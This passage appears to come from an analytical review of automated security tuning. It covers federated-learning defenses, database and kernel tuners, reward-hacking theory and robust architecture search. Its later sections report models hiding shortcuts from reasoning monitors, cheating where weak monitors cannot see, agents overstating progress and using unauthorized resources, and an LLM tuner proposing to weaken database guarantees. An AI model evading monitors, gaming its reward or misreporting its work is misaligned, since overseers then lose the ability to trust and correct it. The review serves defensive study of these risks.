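Defenders answer that the same separation should apply to people. The 61508 Association prefers separate teams for the control and safety systems, with separate documents and test procedures. That seems right, but it doesn't help much if one tired reviewer has to approve hundreds of changes proposed by an optimizer. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss critical safety information when the AI misses it, and can lose the skills they need to run equipment themselves. The FDA's advice to limit a plan to a small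 number of specific changes would at least make the reviewer's job manageable.

The objection that fixed safety rules go out of date is harder to answer. The 61508 Association notes that engineers change control systems far more often than safety systems. This works in a plant because the temperature at which a reactor becomes dangerous stays much the same from year to year, but blocking rules written a year ago may be useless against current attackers.

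One good reply is that only some settings become outdated. Alert thresholds and blocking rules may need frequent revision, and an owner can put them under a plan like the FDA's. New attack methods are no reason to let the optimizer stop the recording, erase the backups or edit its own score. Kachuee and colleagues made roughly this distinction when they let a model rewrite guardrail prompts but kept it away from the scoring code.

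### When the optimizer is the protection

The industrial comparison has a more basic problem. In the reactor example, the learning controller runs production and a separate system restrains it, but a learned intrusion defender is itself the protection, so the rule, read strictly, would forbid building one.

Letting the optimizer choose among approved settings doesn't entirely avoid this. IEC 61511 allows something similar in plants that make products in batches, where the safety system may hold different trip points for different recipes. But if the control system selects the trip points, and its failure could stop the safety system from working, the control system counts as safety-related too.

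A more practical approach is to use the learned defender without depending on it. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, engineers may count a control system that doesn't meet the safety standard as a layer of protection, but they may credit it only with reducing risk by a factor of less than 10. By that rule, the owner of a defender that beats 99% of simulated attacks, as Dutta and colleagues' did, would still plan for more than one in ten real attacks to succeed. Backups that the defender can't erase would limit the damage from destroyed data, but not from stolen data.

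## Does a single price for security buy too little of it?

Supporters of learned tuning want owners to put a price on security and let an optimizer find the best settings at that price. This works only if changing the price changes the amount of protection in the direction the owners expect. In *FedStrategist*, Haque, Kamal and Hossain (2025) expressed the price as a single number. When they varied it twentyfold, their controller chose an undefended method more than nine times out of ten at every price.

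### Three ways to combine updates

Like Palit's controller, FedStrategist defends federated learning. Instead of adjusting how far to trust each device, it picks one of three rules for combining the devices' updates in each round:

- **Plain averaging** takes the mean of all the updates. A single malicious device can pull the mean as far as it likes by sending a large enough update.
- **The median** takes the middle value, separately for each number in the model. Extreme values have little effect as long as most devices are honest.
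- **Krum** keeps one device's update and discards the rest. It adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbors and keeps the update with the lowest total. With N devices, of which f may be malicious, it counts the N − f − 2 nearest neighbors.

Suppose five devices propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 20 for the same number, and the last device is malicious. The average is 4.8 and the median is 1.0. Krum picks the value closest to its two nearest neighbors, which is also 1.0. But Krum relies on honest updates being close together, and they may not be if the devices hold different kinds of data.

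Haque and colleagues used 20 devices, 5 of them malicious, to train a model that sorts small pictures into ten classes. In the loud attack, malicious devices greatly enlarged their updates, for example by a factor of five. In the disguised attack, they matched the average size of the honest updates. These are the final accuracies, in percent:

| Scenario | Averaging | Median | Krum | FedStrategist (λ = 0.5) |
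|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud attack, very uneven data | 20.17 | 27.38 | 10.00 | 28.73 |
| Disguised attack, moderately uneven data | 39.43 | 33.25 | 21.41 | 38.82 |
| Loud attack, nearly even data | 43.29 | 44.39 | 39.97 | 44.31 |

No fixed rule won everywhere, which is a fair argument for a controller that can switch. (The text calls Krum the clear champion of the third scenario, where the table puts it last.)

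The controller looks at three figures in each round: how much the updates vary in size, how well they agree in direction, and how large their average is. From these it predicts the reward for each rule, adds a bonus for rules it knows little about, and picks the highest total. The reward is:

R = (accuracy now − accuracy one round ago) − λ × C

C is a rough measure of how much computing a rule takes. Haque and colleagues set it to 0.1 for averaging, 0.4 for the median and 0.8 for Krum. They describe λ as a setting for the owner's risk tolerance.

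### A dial that turns the wrong way

The median gets a higher reward than averaging only if its accuracy gain in that round is larger by more than λ × (0.4 − 0.1), or 0.3λ. For Krum, the required margin over averaging is 0.7λ. The table shows these margins alongside the controller's choices under the disguised attack.

| λ | Extra gain the median needs | Extra gain Krum needs | Averaging chosen | Median chosen | Krum chosen |
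|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 92% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 94% | 4% | 2% |

The size of these margins depends on the unit of accuracy, which Haque and colleagues never state. If accuracy is measured as a fraction, 0.15 means 15 percentage points in a single round, and 0.60 means more than any of their models learned in a whole run. The controller would then probably have stuck with averaging in the first scenario too, but it beat the median there, so percentage points seem more likely. Even then, the margin at λ = 2 is large, because the median would have to beat averaging by a whole round's typical progress. Averaging raised the model's accuracy from about 10%, the level of random guessing, to 39% in about 50 rounds, or about 0.6 points per round.

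Haque and colleagues label λ = 0.1 "risk-seeking" and λ = 2 "highly risk-averse", and they write that the controller moves toward the median as λ rises. Their formula favors the opposite, because λ multiplies the penalty for running a defense. In the ten-attack example, by contrast, *p* multiplied the missed attacks, so raising it favored the strict threshold. An owner who feared attackers and raised λ, as the labels suggest, would get a controller with less reason to defend.

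The controller's choices don't show a move toward protection either. The percentages fit a run of 50 rounds, although the table's title gives 75, so the twentyfold change in λ replaced only one round of Krum with one round of averaging. The controller may have used the median and Krum in a few rounds only because the bonus for unfamiliar rules encourages trying them. If so, it stopped using the median after two trials.

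### Was averaging the wrong choice?

Haque and colleagues varied λ only under the disguised attack, where averaging was the most accurate rule and also used the fewest resources. An option that is better on everything in the reward should win at any λ from 0 upward, so changing λ should have had almost no effect on the choice. A more useful experiment would have varied λ under the loud attack with very uneven data, where the median was more accurate but used more resources.

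They argue that averaging produced a "fundamentally compromised" model despite its high score, and that their controller accepted a slightly lower score to protect the model's integrity. But they never measured integrity, which they could have done, for example, by testing for hidden backdoors or comparing the model with one trained without attackers. The controller was also hardly cautious, since it used plain averaging in 94% of rounds. Its shortfall of 0.6 points may come from the other three rounds.

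It isn't clear that the disguised attack did much harm. Haque and colleagues specify the size of the malicious updates but not their direction. In the loud attack, malicious devices scaled up their own honest updates. If the disguised attack used the same direction at normal size, its updates would have been nearly the same as honest ones. Averaging would then have been the right choice, and the median would have thrown away useful information.

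If the attack did plant something that ordinary test pictures couldn't reveal, though, no value of λ would have helped, because the reward counts accuracy and computing effort, and such damage affects neither. Similarly, the simulated network defender neglected critical servers because its reward left them out. FedStrategist doesn't show that a fixed weight on security protects too little, since its reward gave security no weight of its own. Palit's controller is better evidence for that worry, because its reward did subtract points for successful backdoors and still rose as they spread.

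### Databases that run faster without a safety net

Database owners face a similar choice, and automatic tuners increasingly make it for them. When a shop's database accepts an order, it normally writes the order to disk before confirming it, so that a power cut can't erase it. Engineers call this durability, but waiting for the disk takes time. According to MySQL's performance rules, owners who can tolerate losing about a second's worth of transactions in a crash can improve performance by relaxing the `innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit` setting.

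*Automatic Database Management System Tuning Through Large-scale Machine Learning*, by Van Aken, Pavlo and colleagues, includes how often a database writes to storage among its examples of settings a tuner has to deal with. Their work led to a commercial tuner, OtterTune. In *How to prevent machine learning from wrecking your database* (Van Aken, 2021), the company explains that its algorithms will learn that skipping disk writes makes a database faster. The algorithms can't determine whether that is a problem, because the possible loss of data is an external cost that they can't measure.

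Adding a penalty for lost orders to the score wouldn't solve this. Tuners usually judge a setting by a short test, often about a minute long. A server that crashes once a year would crash during only one in 525,600 one-minute tests, so the penalty would almost never affect the score. To account for this risk properly, someone has to estimate how often crashes happen and what each would cost, then add the result to the score by hand.

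OtterTune forbids the change. It also bans changes to PostgreSQL's `fsync`, which makes sure that updates physically reach the disk. Turning it off can corrupt a database beyond recovery. Van Aken doesn't report that the tuner ever did this to a customer. Oracle (2026) similarly combines automation with a fixed rule. Its slides on MySQL performance recommend letting the database size its own memory and logs but call full durability mandatory.

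*AgenticDB* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports actual attempts to weaken a database's guarantees. Its tuner uses a language model to diagnose what is slowing a database down and propose new settings. In a write-heavy MySQL test, the tuner proposed a weaker level of isolation between transactions, under which a transaction that reads the same record twice can get two different answers. A separate program, which applies fixed rules and uses no language model, rejected the change because it would alter what the benchmark measured. The rejection took under a hundredth of a second.

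In a PostgreSQL test, the model proposed cutting the database's log to the minimum, which leaves too little information to maintain a standby copy or bring an old backup up to date. The proposal passed the checks and failed only because it conflicted with another setting, which prevented PostgreSQL from restarting. A recovery program then restored the fuller log. If the model had also changed the other setting, the database would presumably have started with the reduced log.

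Yang and colleagues also say that MySQL's durability setting is one the model may adjust when log writes are the bottleneck. Their largest gains over the best rival tuner, 338% on MySQL and 202% on PostgreSQL, came on write-only tests, where weaker durability would help most. The checking program blocks "known dangerous parameters", but the paper doesn't list them or report whether the winning settings kept full durability, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from better tuning and how much, if any, from accepting more risk.

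### Twenty thousand kernel options

Linux offers about 20,000 options for building its kernel, the core of the operating system. In *Wayfinder*, Jung, Crăciunoiu and colleagues (2026) built a program that automatically searches these options, along with thousands of settings that can change while the system runs. The program made one web server 24% faster. They warn that such a program may "overlook, disable, and optimize out" security options, though they don't report that theirs did.

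Jung and colleagues propose fixing important security settings at safe values and having an engineer review the result before anyone uses it. One such setting is address space layout randomization, which puts a program's code and data in unpredictable places in memory so that attackers can't easily find them. Wayfinder's developers would identify the common settings, and users would add any unusual ones. The researchers reason that users must already know about these, or they couldn't run their applications securely. That seems optimistic, because a default setting can protect people who have never heard of it.

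Wayfinder also learned that detailed kernel logging and disk debugging slow a web server down. This is correct, but investigators may need some of those logs after a break-in. If a program scores only speed, turning logging down improves the score because the value of the logs isn't counted.

Other tuners also leave security out of their scores. *TuneAgent* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to choose kernel options by rewarding it for the right answer format, valid settings and better performance. Turning an option off earns the same validity point as turning it on, provided both settings are valid, even if the option is a security protection. During training, another language model estimates the performance.

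A tuner can be called safe even if it doesn't account for durability. *Automatic Configuration Tuning on Cloud Database* (2024), a survey of database tuners, largely uses "safety" to mean avoiding settings that perform worse than the default. By that definition, a setting that makes a database faster is safe even if it can cause the database to lose orders. Pavlo (2026), in *The Final Boss of Agents*, likewise compares tuners by how long a set of queries takes, which falls from 400 seconds to 29 with the best tuner shown. That is reasonable for a benchmark that only reads data, but it doesn't measure durability.

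These works show that people who build tuners consider it a real risk that a tuner will disable a protection on a live system and cause a loss, and that the main safeguard is a list of forbidden changes. None of them reports a case where this happened.

### Choosing from a curve

Owners could choose better if they saw the good options side by side before setting a price. In one experiment, Jung and colleagues tuned Linux for both speed and memory use. They rescaled each quantity so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1, then subtracted memory from speed. These settings scored highest:

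| Rank | Memory (MB) | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 327.72 | 47,002 |
| 2 | 328.57 | 47,215 |
| 3 | 329.67 | 49,375 |

The third-ranked setting handles 5% more requests than the first and uses 0.6% more memory. Many owners would prefer it, but they would never see it if the program returned only the top-ranked setting. It ranked third because of the relative weight given to memory and speed, which nobody chose deliberately. Rescaling set that weight according to how widely each happened to vary.

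No fixed price for memory makes the second setting the best choice. Moving from the first setting to the second adds about 250 requests per second for each extra megabyte, while moving from the second to the third adds about 1,960. Any price low enough to make the second setting better than the first therefore also makes the third better than the second. But an owner with exactly 329 MB to spare would want the second, because the third needs more memory. A trade-off curve, which plots the best available combinations, would show all three settings.

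For an intrusion detector, the curve would plot missed attacks against false blocks at each threshold. Owners could then choose between amounts they understand without first naming a value for *p*. But the curve can show only what somebody measured. For FedStrategist under the disguised attack, a curve of accuracy against computing effort would have only one point, plain averaging, and an owner would learn nothing about integrity from it.

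### Minimums, and who sets the price

A minimum level of protection works well when engineers know which settings are dangerous, as OtterTune's makers did. It is harder to set one for 20,000 kernel options, because probably nobody has a complete list of the options that affect security.

The owner of a federated learning system could ban plain averaging and always use the median. In the three scenarios above, that would have raised accuracy by 7.2 points, lowered it by 6.2 and raised it by 1.1. The ban protects against harmful attacks, but it lowers accuracy by about six points whenever the attack turns out to be harmless. An owner who expects no malicious devices could reasonably decide against it.

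Van Aken writes that a human has to judge whether faster commits are worth the risk of losing data, but it matters a lot who makes that judgment. An engineer whose manager evaluates them on response times benefits from a faster database, while the shop and its customers bear the loss if orders disappear. Similarly, the operator of a federated learning server sets λ, but the people who use the model suffer from any backdoor.

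The people who bear the loss should have a say in how much weight security gets, and they need to see the choice in terms they can judge. A shopkeeper can decide whether a faster checkout is worth losing up to a second of orders in a power cut. Almost nobody could say whether λ should be 0.5 or 2, especially when the setting's labels are reversed. The victims of a backdoor are harder to consult, because nobody knows who they are until an attacker uses it. A fixed minimum level of security is probably more useful to them than a vote on the weight.

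## Can a security metric withstand being optimized?

Even after owners agree on how heavily to penalize a missed attack, they need a count of missed attacks that stays accurate while an optimizer works to lower it. In theory, almost no imperfect measure is completely safe to optimize, but owners can limit the damage if they already have a defender they trust and keep the optimizer from moving too far from it.

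### When a better score can mean worse security

Skalse and colleagues define the problem for a pair of rewards, the true one and a proxy. Write J_true(π) for the true reward that policy π earns on average, and J_proxy(π) for its average proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

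Suppose a small network faces 10 real attacks a day, and its owners score the defense by replaying 10 recorded attacks. They have three policies to choose from:

| Policy | Recorded attacks stopped (proxy) | Real attacks stopped (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Only watch | 0 | 0 |
| Block known bad addresses | 9 | 6 |
| Inspect all traffic | 10 | 10 |

The blocklist's proxy score is too high, but the policies rank in the same order in both columns. As long as these are the only options, switching policies can't raise the proxy score while lowering real protection, so the pair is unhackable.

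That changes if the defender can choose at random. A defender that inspects all traffic on 80% of days and just watches on the rest stops an average of 8 recorded attacks and 8 real ones. Switching from this mixture to the blocklist raises the proxy from 8 to 9 but lowers real protection from 8 to 6. The same is true of any mixture that inspects all traffic on more than 60% but fewer than 90% of days. The proxy can avoid this only by scoring the blocklist at exactly 6, in which case it is no longer an imperfect proxy.

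Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If we consider all policies, including those that act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums have different weights, some small change in behavior will usually raise one and lower the other, and an optimizer that can adjust its behavior in every direction can make that change. The result still holds if we consider only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

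Owners can do better by restricting the options. For any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Abdulkadir's 48 guardrail combinations are a finite set. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the score Abdulkadir used is unhackable, but an owner could test all 48 combinations separately. An owner couldn't test every option available to a language model that can rewrite files.

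What the score leaves out also matters. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and bedroom is safe if it can only choose which rooms to clean. Rewarding it for the attic alone is not, because cleaning the attic then earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, a score can safely leave things out if together they matter no more than any single thing it counts. The CAGE 2 reward that left out the database, front-end and authentication servers failed that test badly.

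An optimized defense can still work even if its metric is hackable. Under the definition, a single bad pair of policies makes a metric hackable, however unlikely the optimizer is to switch between them and however small the loss. In the table, an optimizer that reaches the highest proxy score inspects all traffic, which is also the best policy. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and suggest that a more forgiving definition could ignore small losses of true reward.

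### Sudden drops as optimizers get stronger

They worry more about a proxy that works well early in training, so that people come to trust it, and then stops working. Pan and colleagues had seen this happen when they made their neural networks larger, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation. The bigger networks often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. Four of the five faulty rewards that reduced the true reward did so abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

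The traffic controller's switch to blocking a merging car was one of these sudden drops. In a pandemic simulation, the reward left out the political consequences of restrictions. A larger network imposed restrictions much earlier than a smaller one. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but in practice it would have meant enforcing strict rules before the public saw much illness.

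Size was only one measure of strength. Letting the traffic controller make finer adjustments to a car's acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In an Atari game, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true reward.

This evidence is fairly old and comes from small networks, and it doesn't show that stronger optimizers always do worse. In another version of the Atari game, the larger networks flew better and scored more true points. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Still, testing a score with a weak optimizer doesn't show that it will withstand a stronger one. True performance can drop abruptly, with no earlier decline as a warning, so the owner needs to repeat the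 tests after every upgrade.

In most of Pan and colleagues' cases, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated before problems appeared. A high correlation is therefore not enough to make a metric safe, but it is useful when combined with a limit on how far the optimizer can move.

### Staying close to a defender people trust

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts with how people choose a proxy. People picture how a system normally behaves and pick a measure that tracks what they want under those conditions. For example, average speed tracks short journey times when people drive normally, because human drivers hardly ever wait on a ramp forever.

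They therefore define a proxy relative to a trusted policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward (correlation *r*) over the states and actions that the trusted policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy did. This definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' because it allows a temporary loss as long as the result is better than the starting point.

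They then prove a lower limit on how much the true reward changes:

(true gain) / σ_true ≥ (1/*r*) × [(proxy gain) / σ_proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the trusted policy, and σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies spend their time. For each situation, the new policy's share of time is squared and divided by the trusted policy's share, and χ² is the sum of these results minus 1. It becomes very large when a situation that is rare under the trusted policy is common under the new one.

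For example, suppose a network's logs show whether a machine is compromised, but the network always looks clean when recording is off. The proxy is the share of time the network looks clean, and the true reward is the share of time it really is clean.

| Defender | Clean | Compromised, recording on | Compromised, recording off | Looks clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 80% | 19% | 1% | 81% |
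| Improved | 90% | 9% | 1% | 91% |
| Recording always off | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

An optimizer that sees only the proxy picks the last defender. Laidlaw and colleagues would have it maximize this instead:

proxy reward − σ_proxy × √(1 − *r*²) × √χ²

Here *r* is about 0.97 and σ_proxy about 0.39, so the penalty is 0.097 times √χ². The improved defender has a √χ² of 0.26. It gains 10 points on the proxy and loses 2.5 to the penalty, for a net gain of 7.5. Turning recording off gains 19 points, but √χ² rises to 9.95 and the penalty to 97 points, so the optimizer now picks the improved defender. The formula also guarantees that the improved defender is truly clean at least 7.9 points more often than the trusted one, and the actual improvement is 10 points.

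The guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the trusted policy sometimes reaches, which leaves a serious gap for security. If the trusted defender had never turned recording off, the proxy and the true reward would have agreed perfectly on everything it did, so the correlation would be 1 and the recommended penalty would be 0. The theorem would not cover an optimizer that then turned recording off. An owner would have to prevent this separately, by denying the optimizer access to the recording switch.

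### Similar actions can lead to different places

Developers of language models already use a related penalty, which keeps the model's choice of words close to that of an earlier version. This penalty compares actions, which is easier than comparing the states a policy visits, but it can miss damage from small changes that add up over time.

Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a simulated insulin controller. Its proxy reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin, so the controller learns to give slightly less. Each dose is close to what the trusted policy would have given, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Measuring how much time the patient spends at each blood sugar level detects this drift. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no measure based only on how similar the actions are can provide a general guarantee of this kind.

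They tested both penalties in three of Pan and colleagues' simulations. These are the true rewards, where numbers closer to zero are better:

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Blood sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 |
| Proxy, kept to similar actions | −1,290 | −12.29 | −74,800 |
| Proxy, kept to similar states and actions | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 |
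| Trained on the true reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but only the one based on states and actions improved on the trusted policy in all three simulations. It achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and blood sugar simulations but only 11% in the pandemic simulation.

These results probably overstate the method's performance a little, because each figure comes from the best penalty strength the researchers tried, and they used the true reward to choose it. An owner who could measure the true reward that easily wouldn't need a proxy. The correlation *r* is just as hard to measure on a live network, where nobody knows about every intrusion. Choosing a strength is easier for penalties based on states, which worked over a wider range. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the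 same framework using robust optimization, a family of methods designed for the worst case.

Distance is also an unreliable way to compare the danger of different optimizers. Wahi points out that a large change may lead somewhere the score is still accurate, while a small one may reach a flaw next to the starting point. This is a particular problem with guardrail prompts, because one new line can change a model's behavior a great deal and a long addition may hardly change it. Limiting the number of edited words therefore doesn't limit how much an edit changes what the guardrail blocks.

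### Training on the evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a way to catch misbehavior that isn't obvious from the answer. *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's October 2026 safety report on a new model, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning too. The run was small and not part of any production model.

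Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning alone would have seen a big improvement while the problem was getting worse.

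The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and the second was apparently easier to learn. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence is only one small run and one comparison. The reasoning was still of some use at the end, since the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts.

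A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points and carries a penalty of 40 if a monitor detects it. If the monitor detects half of all shortcuts, taking one loses 10 points on average. If the model stops mentioning shortcuts and the monitor detects only one in ten, taking one gains 6 points on average. The owner could deter shortcuts again by raising the penalty above 100, but that would also increase the benefit of evading the monitor. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues more generally that training can favor breaking a rule whenever doing so earns more reward, after penalties, than following it.

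Other experiments support this. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalizing the cheating that a weak monitor could detect produced models that often cheated in ways it couldn't detect. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares a penalty that grows with the monitor's suspicion, a fixed penalty above a threshold, and dropping suspicious attempts from training. Dropping them gives the model the least information about the monitor. It concludes that the signal has to be strong enough to discourage cheating but not so strong that the model mainly learns to evade the monitor.

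*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that training on a faulty reward can make a model's reasoning less useful for detecting cheating, even when the reward doesn't score the reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating attempts on average.

Intrusion response could have the same problem. If owners penalize a defender for alerts and also use alerts to judge whether it works, suppressing alerts would look the same as stopping attacks.

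### What it takes to protect a measure

Owners should keep at least one good measure of security out of training, such as the Turing Institute researchers' ground-truth score or a hidden set of recorded attacks. This measure should also work differently from the training score. For instance, testing a classifier on more pictures attacked by the same method may not expose gradient masking, in which the classifier defeats an attack by hiding the information the attack relies on.

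Hiding recorded attacks from a detector prevents it from learning from them, and some may be the most informative the company has. The hidden attacks also become a less reliable test with repeated use. Suppose 20 versions of a detector each catch 90% of attacks in the long run, and the owner tests them on the same 100 hidden attacks. By luck alone, the best one will probably catch about 95. If the owner keeps choosing winners this way, the hidden attacks gradually become part of what the detector is optimized for, and somebody has to collect new ones.

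Limiting how far the optimizer may move requires less data but gives up some improvement. The pandemic simulation shows how much improvement can be lost when the trusted policy is mediocre. Nobody can directly calculate how differently two complicated policies spend their time, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network to tell the two apart. They then lower the reward in situations that look unfamiliar. On a computer network, attackers can also cause unfamiliar situations, so a defender that responds well to a new attack could lose reward because its trusted predecessor never faced that kind of attack.

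A simpler limit is to let the optimizer try fewer proposals. If one proposal in a hundred contains a trick that raises its score without improving security, an optimizer that keeps the highest-scoring of 10 proposals has about a 10% chance of encountering such a trick. With 500 proposals, the chance is over 99%. But a smaller search is also less likely to find a real improvement.

The owner should also stop training when the score keeps rising but an independent measure starts to fall. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) gives an example in which AI agents repair something and report on the result. After training, the reported score was close to its maximum, but the agents were making less actual progress on repairs, so someone who checked only the reports would have continued training.

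Such checks take time and sometimes stop a good run. On 100 hidden attacks, a fall from 90 caught to 85 could easily be due to chance, and the owner needs roughly 350 attacks to be reasonably confident that a drop of that size is real. Because the drop can be sudden, the owner also needs to check often and save earlier versions to restore. Pan and colleagues suggested detecting the change by comparing each new policy with a trusted one, which again requires a trusted policy.

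Even then, two measures of the same thing can agree while something else goes wrong. In another task in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, training led agents to complete more work, but they did some of the extra work with resources they weren't authorized to use. Because the extra work was real, a second count of completed work would have confirmed the improvement. The owners would have needed to monitor permissions as well.

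## Does robustness found by automated search survive a new attack?

Image-classifier researchers have spent more than a decade breaking one another's defenses, so they have good evidence about how an optimized security score holds up when the attack changes. Most designs found by automated search stayed about as robust as hand-made ones, or slightly more so, under stronger attacks, but one lost more than two-thirds of its reported robustness. Even the gains that survived were small compared with the effect of how the networks were trained.

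### Attacks and cheap scores

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model fail. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color pictures in ten classes, the attacker may raise or lower each color value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A model's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it still labels correctly after the attack.

Most attacks use the model's gradient, which shows how a small change in each color value would affect the model's error. A one-step attack calculates the gradient once and changes every value by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. It finds more mistakes, but a seven-step attack takes about eight times as long as an ordinary test.

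Neural architecture search, the branch of AutoML that chooses network designs, may have to score thousands of candidates, so each test must take little compute. In *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks*, Kotyan and Vargas (2019) scored each design by adding its accuracy on ordinary pictures to its accuracy on a fixed bank of 2,812 pictures that had already fooled other networks. Their best design mislabeled 42% of the bank, compared with 75% and 82% for designs from two existing search programs that used the same score.

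But the search had selected the design for its performance on those same pictures, and none of them was made to fool the new network. Liu, Cheng and Jin (2022) raise a similar objection in *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures*.

### Twenty thousand candidates

Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity*, built a more careful search. They wanted the most robust design for a given computing budget, such as 2 billion operations per picture. Widening a network usually makes it more robust, so a search that ignores size tends to pick whatever is largest. Their method works like this:

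1. Train eight large networks of different widths against seven-step attacks. Each contains every candidate design as a part, so a candidate can borrow its weights instead of training from scratch.
2. Run a candidate in all eight. In each, measure its accuracy on ordinary pictures and under a one-step attack, and average the two.
3. Fit a curve through the eight averages and read off the expected score at the target size.
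4. Do this for 200 random designs, then train a small program to predict the score from the design alone.
5. Run 2,500 new designs through the predictor, measure the 50 most promising, and use the results to improve the predictor. Repeat this step eight times.
6. Train the winner from scratch at the target size and test it with stronger attacks.

The predictor evaluated about 20,000 designs, and 600 were actually measured. This took 1.3 days on one graphics processor, apparently excluding the time to train the eight large networks.

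The curve in step 3 matters because the best design can depend on network width. In one of the narrow networks, one design scored 0.594 and another 0.572. In the widest network, the first scored 0.636 and the second 0.648, even though the second used 20% fewer operations. A search that scored only narrow networks would have picked the wrong design for a large one.

### Accuracy, robustness and size in one number

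A plain average counts a point of ordinary accuracy as equal to a point of robust accuracy. A network with 97% ordinary and 7% robust accuracy therefore scores 52, the same as one with 60% and 44%. Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, prefer the harmonic mean:

score = 2 × ordinary × robust / (ordinary + robust)

This gives the first network 13 and the second 51, so high ordinary accuracy can't make up for almost no robustness. To account for size, they multiply the score by the size of a baseline network and divide by the size of the network being scored. One EfficientNet labels twice as many attacked pictures correctly as the smallest EfficientNet, but it is 3.7 times as large, so its adjusted score is about half as high.

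Wang, Sapkota and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness*, build size into the reward of an RL program that shrinks a large network:

reward = C(2 − C) × (robust accuracy of the small network / robust accuracy of the original)

Here C is the degree of compression, roughly the share of the network that the program removes. Removing half without losing robustness scores 0.75. Removing 80% scores 0.96 times the accuracy ratio, which is still slightly higher (0.77) if the network loses a fifth of its robust accuracy. By the end of training, any network over the computing budget scores −1.

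The program measures robust accuracy on only 256 pictures, so each measurement is typically off by about three percentage points by chance alone. Many of the differences researchers report between designs are smaller than that.

### Gradient masking

A candidate may score well because few small changes to its input make it fail, or only because gradient masking keeps the attack from finding the changes that do.

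Suppose a network starts by rounding every color value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to a value usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. But a change of 8 moves many values to the next multiple, and an attacker who tries different changes may still find a harmful combination.

Nobody has to build this in deliberately. A search keeps the designs on which the attack fails, whatever the reason.

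Ning and colleagues measured how badly masking can distort a search by ranking 200 random designs in different ways. When they trained the shared network against seven-step attacks, the ranking under a one-step attack closely matched the ranking under a seven-step attack, with a correlation of 0.97. When they used the one-step attack for training as well, the correlation with the stronger ranking fell to 0.085, which is practically none. Scoring with a cheap attack did little harm, but training with one made the score useless. (These were random designs, so the ranking could still be wrong among the few at the top, which are the ones a search cares about.)

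Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used one-step training throughout their search in *Anti-Bandit Neural Architecture Search for Model Defense*. Their program, ABanditNAS, starts with nine possible operations for each connection in the network and keeps dropping the least promising until one is left. The search finished in under two hours on one graphics processor. After the researchers trained the chosen design against seven-step attacks, it labeled 58.74% of pictures correctly against seven-step attacks and 50.51% against twenty-step attacks. They noted that these were their best results and called them "unstable".

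### Tests with stronger attacks

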